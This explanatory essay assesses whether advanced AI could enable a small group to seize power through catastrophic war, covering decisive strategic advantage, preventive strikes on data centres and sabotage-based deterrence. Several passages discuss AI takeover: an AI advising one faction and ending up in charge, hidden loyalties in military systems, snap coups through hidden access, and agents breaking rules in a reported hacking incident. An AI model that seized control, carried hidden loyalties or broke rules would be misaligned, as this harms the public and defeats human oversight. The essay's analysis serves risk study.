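# Whether advanced AI could enable a seizure of power through catastrophic conflict

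## What the claim is and the steps it depends on

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a few people could use it to take control of a country, or of most of the world, and that a very destructive war could let them do it. AI might help them start or win the war, or the war might give a leader an excuse to turn AI on opponents at home. This claim is about people taking power; whether an AI system could seize control for its own purposes is a separate question.

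A *catastrophic conflict* is a war or campaign of attacks that kills people on a mass scale or leaves major states unable to function, as the Second World War did. A border skirmish is too small to count. A *seizure of power* means unlawfully taking control of one or more states, for example when a candidate loses an election but takes office anyway.

Conflict can help such people in two ways. It can be a justification for extraordinary powers. A president who tells the country that an enemy is close to winning may get measures that no legislature would grant in peacetime, such as censorship, a postponed election, or automated forces under the president's personal command. This can work even if nobody is defeated. Conflict can also be a means of removing rivals by force, which does require victory. The rivals may be foreign states, or the generals, judges and legislators who stand in the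 way at home.

These roles require different kinds of evidence. There is a long historical record of how courts, officers and voters behave in an emergency. Nobody has seen what a much more capable AI could do to a nuclear-armed enemy, so arguments about that rely on engineering and on older arms races. Writers also disagree about where the danger lies. Some expect a state with a large AI lead to win a world war, others expect its rivals to attack first out of fear, and others worry mainly about a coup at home under cover of the fighting. Sceptics think that anyone who wanted lasting control would do better to avoid a war.

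### The five steps

Every version depends on the same five things:

1. An actor gains an AI capability that others lack.
2. A conflict begins.
3. The actor's side wins the conflict, or at least survives it.
4. A small group, and not the whole state, controls that side.
5. The control lasts.

The five steps can happen in a different order. For example, a president who uses the war as a justification may take over the state long before the state wins anything. But all five steps are necessary, so the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step.

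The capability most writers have in mind is *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chess programs already far surpass grandmasters, but only at chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligent system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

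One actor might be the only one with advanced AI because of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress becomes very fast. If this took hours or weeks, the first project to begin could end up far ahead of everyone else, but over months or years several projects might advance together. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on a personal blog that reviews the idea, argues that today's language models are evidence for the slower course, which makes a runaway lead less likely.

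A gap can also open without an intelligence explosion. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that someone could create one at once by hacking the leading systems, giving them hidden loyalties, or commandeering them by law or force. Control of hardware further limits who could gain such a lead. By their figures, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

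A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the phrase, separated having the advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to act. The essay's example is a biological weapon that would kill nearly everyone. A terrorist group might accept that outcome, but a democracy would not have the weapon as an option. Bostrom's usage is clearer because it separates whether an actor could overcome its rivals from whether it would, but the example shows why nobody can answer the second question without knowing who the actor is.

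The actor with the lead may start the conflict, or somebody may attack it. A *preventive war* is one begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies this idea to the two leading AI powers. If the United States were clearly heading for an overwhelming military advantage, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could. A third party may also start a *catalytic war* by deliberately provoking two other states into fighting each other.

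Secrecy can also push towards violence. A state that reveals an overwhelming weapon may get its way by threat alone. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a drone swarm hidden in an AI laboratory, which is valuable only while the state does not know about it, so its owner can benefit only by using it. The essay also describes a way to gain a decisive advantage without fighting, in which a group of countries runs a joint AI project under a treaty and punishes any member that breaks away. A large lead therefore need not end in war, and anyone who argues that it will has to explain why the peaceful routes would fail.

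**Winning or surviving.** The obstacle to winning a war between nuclear powers is *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A *disarming first strike* would have to destroy or disable all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, since even one that survived could be used to retaliate. The analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey disagree about whether AI could make it possible to find and disable every submarine and mobile launcher. Surviving is a much lower bar than winning, because a leader who wants the war only as a justification for seizing power does not have to disarm anybody, so long as there is still a state to rule.

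### Why a victorious state is not yet a small group in power

If a state gets this far and its enemies are beaten or exhausted, that does not necessarily mean a *small group* controls it. A small group here means a few people, or even one, who can act without the consent of wider institutions, as a founder who owns most of a company's voting shares can within the company. Britain was on the winning side in 1945, but Winston Churchill still needed the consent of its voters, who removed him from office before the war with Japan was over.

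Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, makes the same distinction for the whole world. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic in which the inhabitants or their representatives decide. Even if an AI-driven war ended with a single power at the highest level, that power would not necessarily be a dictatorship.

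Dependence on other people usually keeps a winning leader in check. Heads of state have had to rely on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Stead and Hobbs think that AI systems loyal to one person could do much of the coalition's work, which would weaken its hold on the leader. Ordinary people have had a weaker hold of the same kind, because states needed them as soldiers and workers. AI matters most in this part of the argument, which hardly depends on how well AI fights abroad. A war could speed up the shift from people to AI, since an army under pressure may deploy automated forces before anyone has settled whose orders they follow.

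A group that is not yet in charge would have to take over by a *coup*, an illegal seizure of a state's government by people who use force, the threat of force, or the powers of their office. In the familiar kind, a few colonels occupy the television station overnight. In an *executive coup*, the sitting head of government moves against the state's other institutions, for instance by sending soldiers to lock the doors of parliament.

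A second gap comes later, between seizing one government and concentrating power worldwide. *Power concentration* means that a few people make the decisions that matter and nobody can check them. A company town, where one firm owns the houses, the shop and the newspaper, comes close to it on a small scale. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a successful power grab over even the strongest government would fall short of this for the world, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. A coup in one country may go a long way towards power concentration, but the war, or something else, would still have to deal with the other states, which would have their own armies and economies.

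**Lasting.** The last step is keeping control after the emergency ends. Control can end when rulers die, foreign competitors overtake badly run states, or populations withdraw their cooperation. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks. For example, a self-reinforcing lead in AI would keep competitors behind, and values built into AI systems could outlive the person who chose them. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might be stable forever. His claim depends on technologies that do not exist yet, so it deserves less weight than the observation about ruling coalitions, which is based on how states have actually worked.

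Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration in three parts: an actor acquires power through AI, disempowers the majority, and entrenches the result. This definition doesn't require war. Economic dominance or control over what people read could take its place, so anyone who claims that AI could enable a seizure of power through conflict needs to explain what the fighting adds.

### Who might act

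MacAskill and Moorhouse list who might capture an automated military: a country's enemies, insiders at the companies that build it, and people already in political power. They add that a non-state actor might build such a force from scratch. Adding military officers to these groups gives the following scenarios.

| Who acts | Conflict as a justification | Conflict as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Emergency powers, and AI forces that answer to the leader in person | Victory removes foreign rivals, and the forces that won it can then turn on opponents at home |
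| Military officers | The argument that civilians cannot meet the danger | Wartime command of automated weapons gives them the strength to remove the government |
| AI company leaders | The state hands them defence work in a hurry, with few checks | Hidden loyalties in military systems, or a private automated force, let them overpower the state |
| Outsiders (a foreign government or a private group) | Very little, since they hold no office that an emergency could enlarge | They capture another country's military AI, or provoke a war that ruins the states able to stop them |

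A head of state needs the least from a war, because they already have an office, an army and lawful ways to ask for more of both. Outsiders would have to gain nearly all of this from the war. Their one advantage is in cyberattacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that a successful intrusion into an automated army could give the attacker command of it, whereas a bomb only destroys a weapon. The case in which outsiders build a private army is more speculative, because it depends on a very fast expansion of AI-run industry and on a government that fails to notice or act.

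### Where the idea comes from, and why it is current

The elements of this argument are older than modern AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, drawing on the work of the historian Marc Trachtenberg, reports that only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that changed. The proposal never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of people who would die. It is debatable how decisive the American lead was, but the episode is evidence against assuming that a state will attack because it expects to lose its advantage.

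Others hoped to end the danger by unifying the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that the century would finish with the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of these happened.

Neither the hawks nor Russell had a reason to think that one side's lead would keep growing by itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave one in 1965 when he observed that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines. In 2005, Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that could produce a singleton. He thought that a war with weapons of mass destruction could bring one about sooner, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he also argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage.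 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in American policy circles with *Situational Awareness* (2024), which describes a race between the United States and China.

In most of this writing, the main actor is a country or a project, and there is less discussion of who gives the orders inside it. Work on AI-enabled coups has addressed that question since 2025. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI concentrates power, so many of the arguments have had few critics so far.

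By October 2026 the first step looks less hypothetical than it did when Bostrom wrote. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering, and they see this as "arguably" the early stages of an intelligence explosion, though engineering is only part of research. They also cite two August 2026 reports, one by OpenAI and one by METR, which tests AI models, on a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They use the incident as evidence that AI systems break rules, but it is also relevant to cyber capability. It is only weak evidence that AI could hack a nuclear command system, which is a far harder target than a company's servers.

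## The view that a large lead in AI could win a world war

The boldest version of the argument is that a state far enough ahead in AI could defeat every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. The general argument comes from Bostrom, who wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its own security. He thought the agency could be a state, an elite group or a single person.

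Later writers apply this to today's great powers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a "strategic monopoly" that would let a state "reshape world affairs on its own terms". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes both works as statements of what it calls the dominance doctrine. This is the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise its opponents quickly and with few resources.

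None of these writers proposes a war of conquest. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead so that it can set the terms of a peace. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney explains that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets close to a monopoly. But if the capability they describe is possible, a leader who wanted a war could have that capability too.

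### From research to weapons

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion, in which a project can run more copies of its AI instead of hiring more researchers. Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks a small initial lead could then grow rapidly. He sees many orders of magnitude of improvement still to come in chip production and algorithms, so the process could go a long way before reaching limits.

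The faster AI capability grows, the larger the advantage that a given lead in time provides. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book, as KatjaGrace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary written for an online reading group. A second project might start growing rapidly before the first had finished, and still be far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

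The lead widens in this way only while progress is speeding up, and it narrows again when progress slows. So the claim that any gap could only grow, which Amadori and colleagues attribute to the dominance doctrine, is too strong. Theft could also close the gap. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China might steal the weights of an American model (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy) and start its own intelligence explosion.

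Aschenbrenner then imagines this workforce of automated scientists turning to military research and compressing the twentieth century's advances in military technology into less than a decade. Tank armies would replace horses and trenches in a couple of years, and supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles would follow a couple of years later. His main evidence that such a gap would decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar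 mismatch.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that a fairly ordinary technological gap can decide a battle between large armies. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's crews had trained for years on their equipment. Taking control of a country is also much harder than destroying its army. The coalition stopped once it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

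Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were ...". Readers who discussed the same example under KatjaGrace's summary pointed out that the Spaniards had other advantages besides technology. They carried diseases to which they were immune, they took leaders hostage, and local rebels joined them in large numbers, wrongly expecting to benefit. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would find allies too. This is a fair reply, but it makes victory depend on how divided the enemy is as well as on who has the better technology.

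New designs also have to become working weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* collects critics' objections that this may take a lot of energy and slow physical experiments, and that a new weapon may fail the first time it is used. Aschenbrenner concedes that such frictions exist, but he expects AI to automate the factories too, which would give the leading state more weapons as well as better ones.

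Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a dissent for KatjaGrace's summary, doubts that a small group could gain such a lead by itself. New technologies usually spread because their owners gain most by selling them widely, and a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. But a state that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold increase to match all the others combined, if their output stayed the same. So the large-lead view is much more plausible for a state than for a company, and a small group that hoped to win a world war would probably need to control a great power first.

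### Submission, a disarming war, or a war of production

Under the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the winner only has to be able to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. It would not have to occupy other countries. A leading state might achieve this by making its rivals submit without a fight, disarming them in a short war, or outproducing them in a long one.

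Aschenbrenner hopes that China and other adversaries will submit. He proposes that the United States offer them a deal once its victory is clear. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return they would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs. He expects them to agree because they will know that they have lost.

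The guarantee is the weak point, because once one state dominates all the others, none of them can enforce it. Delaney suggests building the guarantee into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to create a new AI without the same safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

The Baruch plan is a precedent of sorts, and a discouraging one. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed that an international agency take control of them and that no state be able to veto the penalties for breaking the rules. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review magazine article based on Bostrom's book, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that America's allies could easily outvote his own. By 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb. But the plan did not come with an ultimatum,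 and a rival facing an immediate threat of destruction might well respond differently from one considering an offer from a stronger power.

War becomes likely when the rival refuses, or when the leading state thinks a threat would only give the rival time to prepare.

A short war would have to begin with a successful disarming first strike. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for this. The leap in military capability must be very sudden, since otherwise other states would keep pace or intervene to halt the project, and the new weapons must overcome the rival's second-strike capability. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage has to believe superintelligence would meet these conditions, but they don't argue that it would.

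Aschenbrenner believes that a large lead in AI could win a world war. He expects better sensors to find mobile launchers on land and even the quietest submarines, huge numbers of tiny drones to sabotage the enemy's nuclear weapons, and much better missile defences to intercept any that are still launched. If the intelligence explosion were fast, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down older militaries before the leader had built much new equipment. Delaney is more doubtful and thinks dozens of warheads might survive such an attack on a nuclear arsenal.

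Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get what it wants. With an overwhelming advantage, it also suffers very little harm in doing so. A state could be certain to win a nuclear war and still lose several of its cities, which would make its advantage decisive but far from overwhelming. Aschenbrenner claims an overwhelming advantage when he writes of destroying a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". The distinction matters a lot for a small group that wants to rule afterwards, since it needs a country that still works and people who will still obey it.

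The remaining possibility is that the leading state wins a long war by outproducing its rival, much as the Allies outproduced Germany and Japan. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that automated labour could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, and he imagines factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the faster one is 1.6 times as large after two years, 3.2 times after five, and about ten times after ten. These differences are enormous by historical standards, but they take years to build up, and the other side can anticipate them.

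A nuclear-armed rival could act before it had lost, either by threatening to use its weapons while they still worked or by automating its own factories. Aschenbrenner responds that the leader could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile, but it would have to finish them before the rival acted. A war of production therefore looks most promising against a country without nuclear weapons, or one whose leaders would rather accept defeat than start a nuclear exchange.

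### Why a lead that might fade is a temptation

The danger comes from leads that may not last. If a lead were certain to grow, its holder would have no reason to hurry, because victory would become easier every month. KatjaGrace reports that Bostrom's historical examples include leading technology projects that were only a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to use a decisive strategic advantage would have a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity. Waiting might bring a better one, but it might also let a rival catch up, and the holder could not be sure which would happen amid the uncertainty of war.

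Two parts of the large-lead view, that a lead feeds on itself and that its holder has little time to use it, do not fit together very well. A lead that feeds on itself strongly gives its holder time. The two are compatible if the holder doesn't know which kind of lead it has, which seems to be the realistic case. A strike on the rival's AI programme would then look attractive, since it could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Aschenbrenner writes of a limited window before somebody pulls away for good, during which everyone will have a big incentive to disable the enemy's computing clusters.

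The American nuclear monopoly was a lead of this kind, and some people outside the armed forces agreed with the officers who wanted to use it. Dialogue Review names Bertrand Russell, who at times supported preventive nuclear war, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. The article follows Bostrom in giving several reasons why human states hold back in such cases. They dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Their leaders depend on coalitions that may split over the plan or its results. The death toll that troubled Eisenhower might also have reduced public support for the government.

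Bostrom used these reasons to explain why a superintelligent machine might seize an opportunity that people would pass up. Some of these reasons would also be weaker for people who had such a machine working for them. If AI could disarm every other country without killing anyone, much of the moral and political objection would disappear. A leader with loyal AI systems would have less to fear from a split in the coalition. But the leader would still be risking everything on a weapon that nobody had used in war, and would probably have to rely on the AI's own estimate of whether the weapon would work.

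### Whether the AI would win instead of its owners

An obvious objection to this view is that the AI might end up in charge. Amadori and colleagues note that the dominance doctrine assumes that the operators of a superintelligent system will be able to control it. Many other researchers agree about how powerful such a system would be but expect humanity to lose control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors are close to this position, since they think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve itself at full speed.

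Katzke and Futerman argue that, however likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence, anyone who says the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces must admit that it could also defeat those of the state that built it. They add that only extremely rapid progress would give a decisive military advantage, and that the risk of losing control is in theory highest when progress is that rapid. A race increases the risk because it gives competitors a reason to build the system before they know how to control it.

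Aschenbrenner responds that a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a two-month lead. Bostrom (2017) gives a similar example, in which a team needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the AI is working. In a tight race, any team that took this time might lose the lead to a less careful one.

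This is right, but the lead needed to win a war may differ greatly in length from the lead needed to make AI safe. If progress is fast enough, a two-month lead might be enough to overpower everybody else, but Bostrom's careful team needs six months. So when a short lead is most useful in war, those who hold it also have the least time to find out whether their AI will obey them.

Even so, people could seize power for a time with the help of an AI that has goals of its own. Kokotajlo suggests, in the same discussion of Bostrom's book, that an AI takeover might look like a third world war between human factions rather than a war between robots and people, with the AI advising one faction on strategy and somehow ending up in charge when the fighting was over. Until then, that faction would have been winning. Its leaders might already have defeated foreign rivals and removed their opponents at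 home, and the people living under them would have lost their say in government whatever happened next.

Loss of control is therefore mainly an objection to the last of the five steps, that the group's power lasts. It is a weaker objection to the earlier steps, although the reply requires the AI to cooperate until the war is won. If the AI turned on its owners during the war, they might not win and could even lose their own state.

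### Who would rule the winning state

Even if the AI follows orders, the large-lead view leaves open who would give them. Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States and China as single decision-makers, and that this fits the United States less well because private companies there make many of the key decisions about AI.

Writing about dictatorships, Aschenbrenner warns that a single political leader could wholly control a robotic army and police force, and would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. He trusts the constitutional order to prevent this in the United States, though he admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. But a robotic army built for perfect obedience would obey an American president just as well as it would a dictator, unless its designers had made it refuse unlawful orders.

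Katzke and Futerman argue that any system that gave a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give those who control it unprecedented power at home. They think a race makes this more likely, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without any public say. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps an engineer or a hacker with hidden access, overrides the existing political and military authorities.

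Who could do this may depend on where the lead came from. Bostrom thinks a company or a few individuals would be more likely to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. A lead in hardware would favour governments and others who are already rich and powerful, though not necessarily a large number of people. His book also distinguishes between the number of people who work on a project and the number who control it, and a national project could employ tens of thousands of people and still answer to one of them.

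## The view that fear of losing the race would start the war

A government that expects its rival to win the race for superintelligence may attack before the race is over. It could do so even if AI cannot yet win a world war, as long as it believes that AI soon will be able to and that force can still prevent this.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues that a state might attack because it feared that AI was about to let its rival disarm a nuclear power, even if AI could never make this possible. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Much of this literature refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, but it raises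 the same fear.

### Why two rational states might fight

Wars between rational states are hard to explain because both sides lose people and money, so both should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80% of the spoils, both would be better off than if they fought.

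In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why such deals fail. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate its air force. The other is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot convincingly promise to keep the deal later. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but he found this explanation less convincing because states can usually trade something else or draw lots.

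Delaney thinks that both problems apply to superintelligence. Satellites can count tanks and give a fair idea of how much computing power a country has, but they cannot show which algorithms a data centre is running or how capable the resulting AI is. Judging a rival's AI will get harder if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Misjudging a rival's strength has been dangerous before. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in bombers, and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), these beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

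More openness might reduce the fear of losing the race. In the first paper in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got. She therefore suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the next paper because he thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Delaney leans towards openness but recognises that a government might become more frightened if it learned how far behind it was.

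He considers the commitment problem more serious. Normally, a country that breaks a treaty loses trade and military partners. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from this, so its rivals could not rely on any promise it had made beforehand, including a promise to share the wealth that superintelligence creates.

How much this matters depends on whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50% if one country develops it alone. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably stop an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Both estimates are personal judgements.

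### A worked example

Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100 to each. The weaker state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 5% chance once its rival has superintelligence. Fighting costs it 10, whether it wins or loses.

If it fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, a later war would be worth 5 − 10 = −5, so it would give in without fighting and end up with about 0. It therefore fights now.

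If war would do 60 units of damage to the state instead, fighting now is worth 50 − 60 = −10. Waiting is still worth about 0, so the state waits, even though it knows it will lose what it has. Nuclear weapons can keep the peace this way by making war so destructive that a state may prefer to be at its rival's mercy.

A deal would be better for both sides. If the rival would also lose 10 from a war, each side can expect 40 from fighting today, compared with 50 from an even split of the stake. But once the weaker state's chance of winning has fallen to 5%, the rival has no reason to leave it with 50. The weaker state foresees this commitment problem, so it does not accept the offer.

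The example assumes that an attack would stop the rival's project, when it might only delay it. It also assumes that the choice is between full-scale war and nothing, although a small strike might bring much smaller losses. And losing to a superintelligent rival might be far worse than a payoff of 0, for instance if the losing state ceased to exist.

The weaker state is also certain that the balance is about to change. Suppose instead that the chance is only 50%, and that otherwise the two states go on sharing the stake equally. Waiting is then worth 25, and the state should attack only if the harm it would suffer from war is less than 25. If the chance is 10%, waiting is worth 45, and the state should attack only if that harm is less than 5. These probabilities roughly match the two estimates in the exchange between Delaney and his reader. If governments share the reader's estimate, very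 few wars would do them little enough harm to be worth starting.

Finally, the example treats a state as one person who suffers all the harm of a war. A ruler who would enjoy the whole prize but suffer only a quarter of the harm would count 60 in harm to the country as only 15. Fighting would then be worth 35 to the ruler, who would start a war that the country as a whole should avoid. This is more likely when a government has to answer to fewer people.

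### How likely a preventive war is

The most careful study of the question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what its approach would do to relations between states. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

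- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The worked example omits the last of these and assumes that the rival will take everything it can. A state that expects to be able to live tolerably alongside its rival has much less reason to attack. Britain, for example, is far behind the United States in AI but does not bomb American data centres.

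Burdette and Demelash think the danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. The danger is lower if AI spreads gradually through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark points out that the more successfully people warn governments about powerful AI, the more reason those governments may have to attack each other.

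Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent somebody else from getting one. Both conclusions also appear in the published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The first conclusion is plausible because many conditions must hold at once. Leaders have to expect a large, fast and lasting shift, see the rival as a mortal threat, and believe that force would work without leading to a war that destroys them too. AI also may not look like a weapon. Another of Delaney's readers expected it to appear mostly as a harmless commercial product, with military uses emerging gradually, as they did with computers.

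China's beliefs matter most here because it is the country most likely to fall behind. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. While they remain sceptical, they have little reason to start a war over it. But he expects China to watch American projects closely, and he doubts that those projects are secure enough to keep China out. So the scepticism might disappear late in the race, with little time left for diplomacy.

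The second conclusion matters more for the seizure of power. If a trailing state's attack succeeds, nobody gets a monopoly, but if the leading state's attack succeeds, that state keeps a capability nobody else has and its closest competitor is in ruins. It has then completed three of the five steps towards a seizure of power: it has the capability, the conflict has begun, and it has won. The other two steps are that a small group controls the state and that its control lasts.

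The leader could also plausibly be more tempted to attack than the state behind it. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do than a state that is only worried about it. The leader can also use AGI in the attack, which may then take fewer resources and be more likely to work. But a leader confident of staying ahead can wait, so the temptation is strongest when the rival is close behind.

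People in Washington now discuss strikes of this sort openly. In August 2026, the American security think tank CNAS published a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI might change the balance of power between the United States and China (CNAS, 2026). Stokes stresses that a state would have to put AGI to use before gaining wealth or power from it, but he also wants the US government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first. At an online event, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to a *South China Morning Post* story that ludditus quotes in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

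*US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists the proposal as a hazard and reports that it was widely criticised as reckless. The entry is an AI-generated summary and omits the condition about a surprise breakthrough. One analyst's proposal is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it shows that the idea has spread beyond a few AI researchers. Data centres have also been attacked in an ordinary war, when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was already fighting the United States, though, and was not trying to win an AI race.

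### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of an attack could prevent the race from getting that far. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation because sabotage is fairly easy.

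The threat is supposed to calm both sides. The leading state gives up its bid because it expects to lose the project before it succeeds. The trailing state does not have to start a war in a panic because it knows it can stop its rival later by gentler means.

In the worked example, the weaker state attacks when it would lose little by attacking. Making sabotage easier and less risky therefore makes attacks more likely, unless the threat alone makes the leader stop. If the threat fails to deter the leader, the trailing state has a strong reason to carry it out.

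Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A later essay by one of them, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

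The biggest weakness of the nuclear analogy is that MAIM has no threshold for action. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the harm is done, in response to a training run that may look much like the previous one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors partly answer this in their original proposal. A saboteur does not have to destroy every data centre, because a cyberattack might spoil a project without any bombing. They want states to set out in advance how their responses would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable uses of AI.

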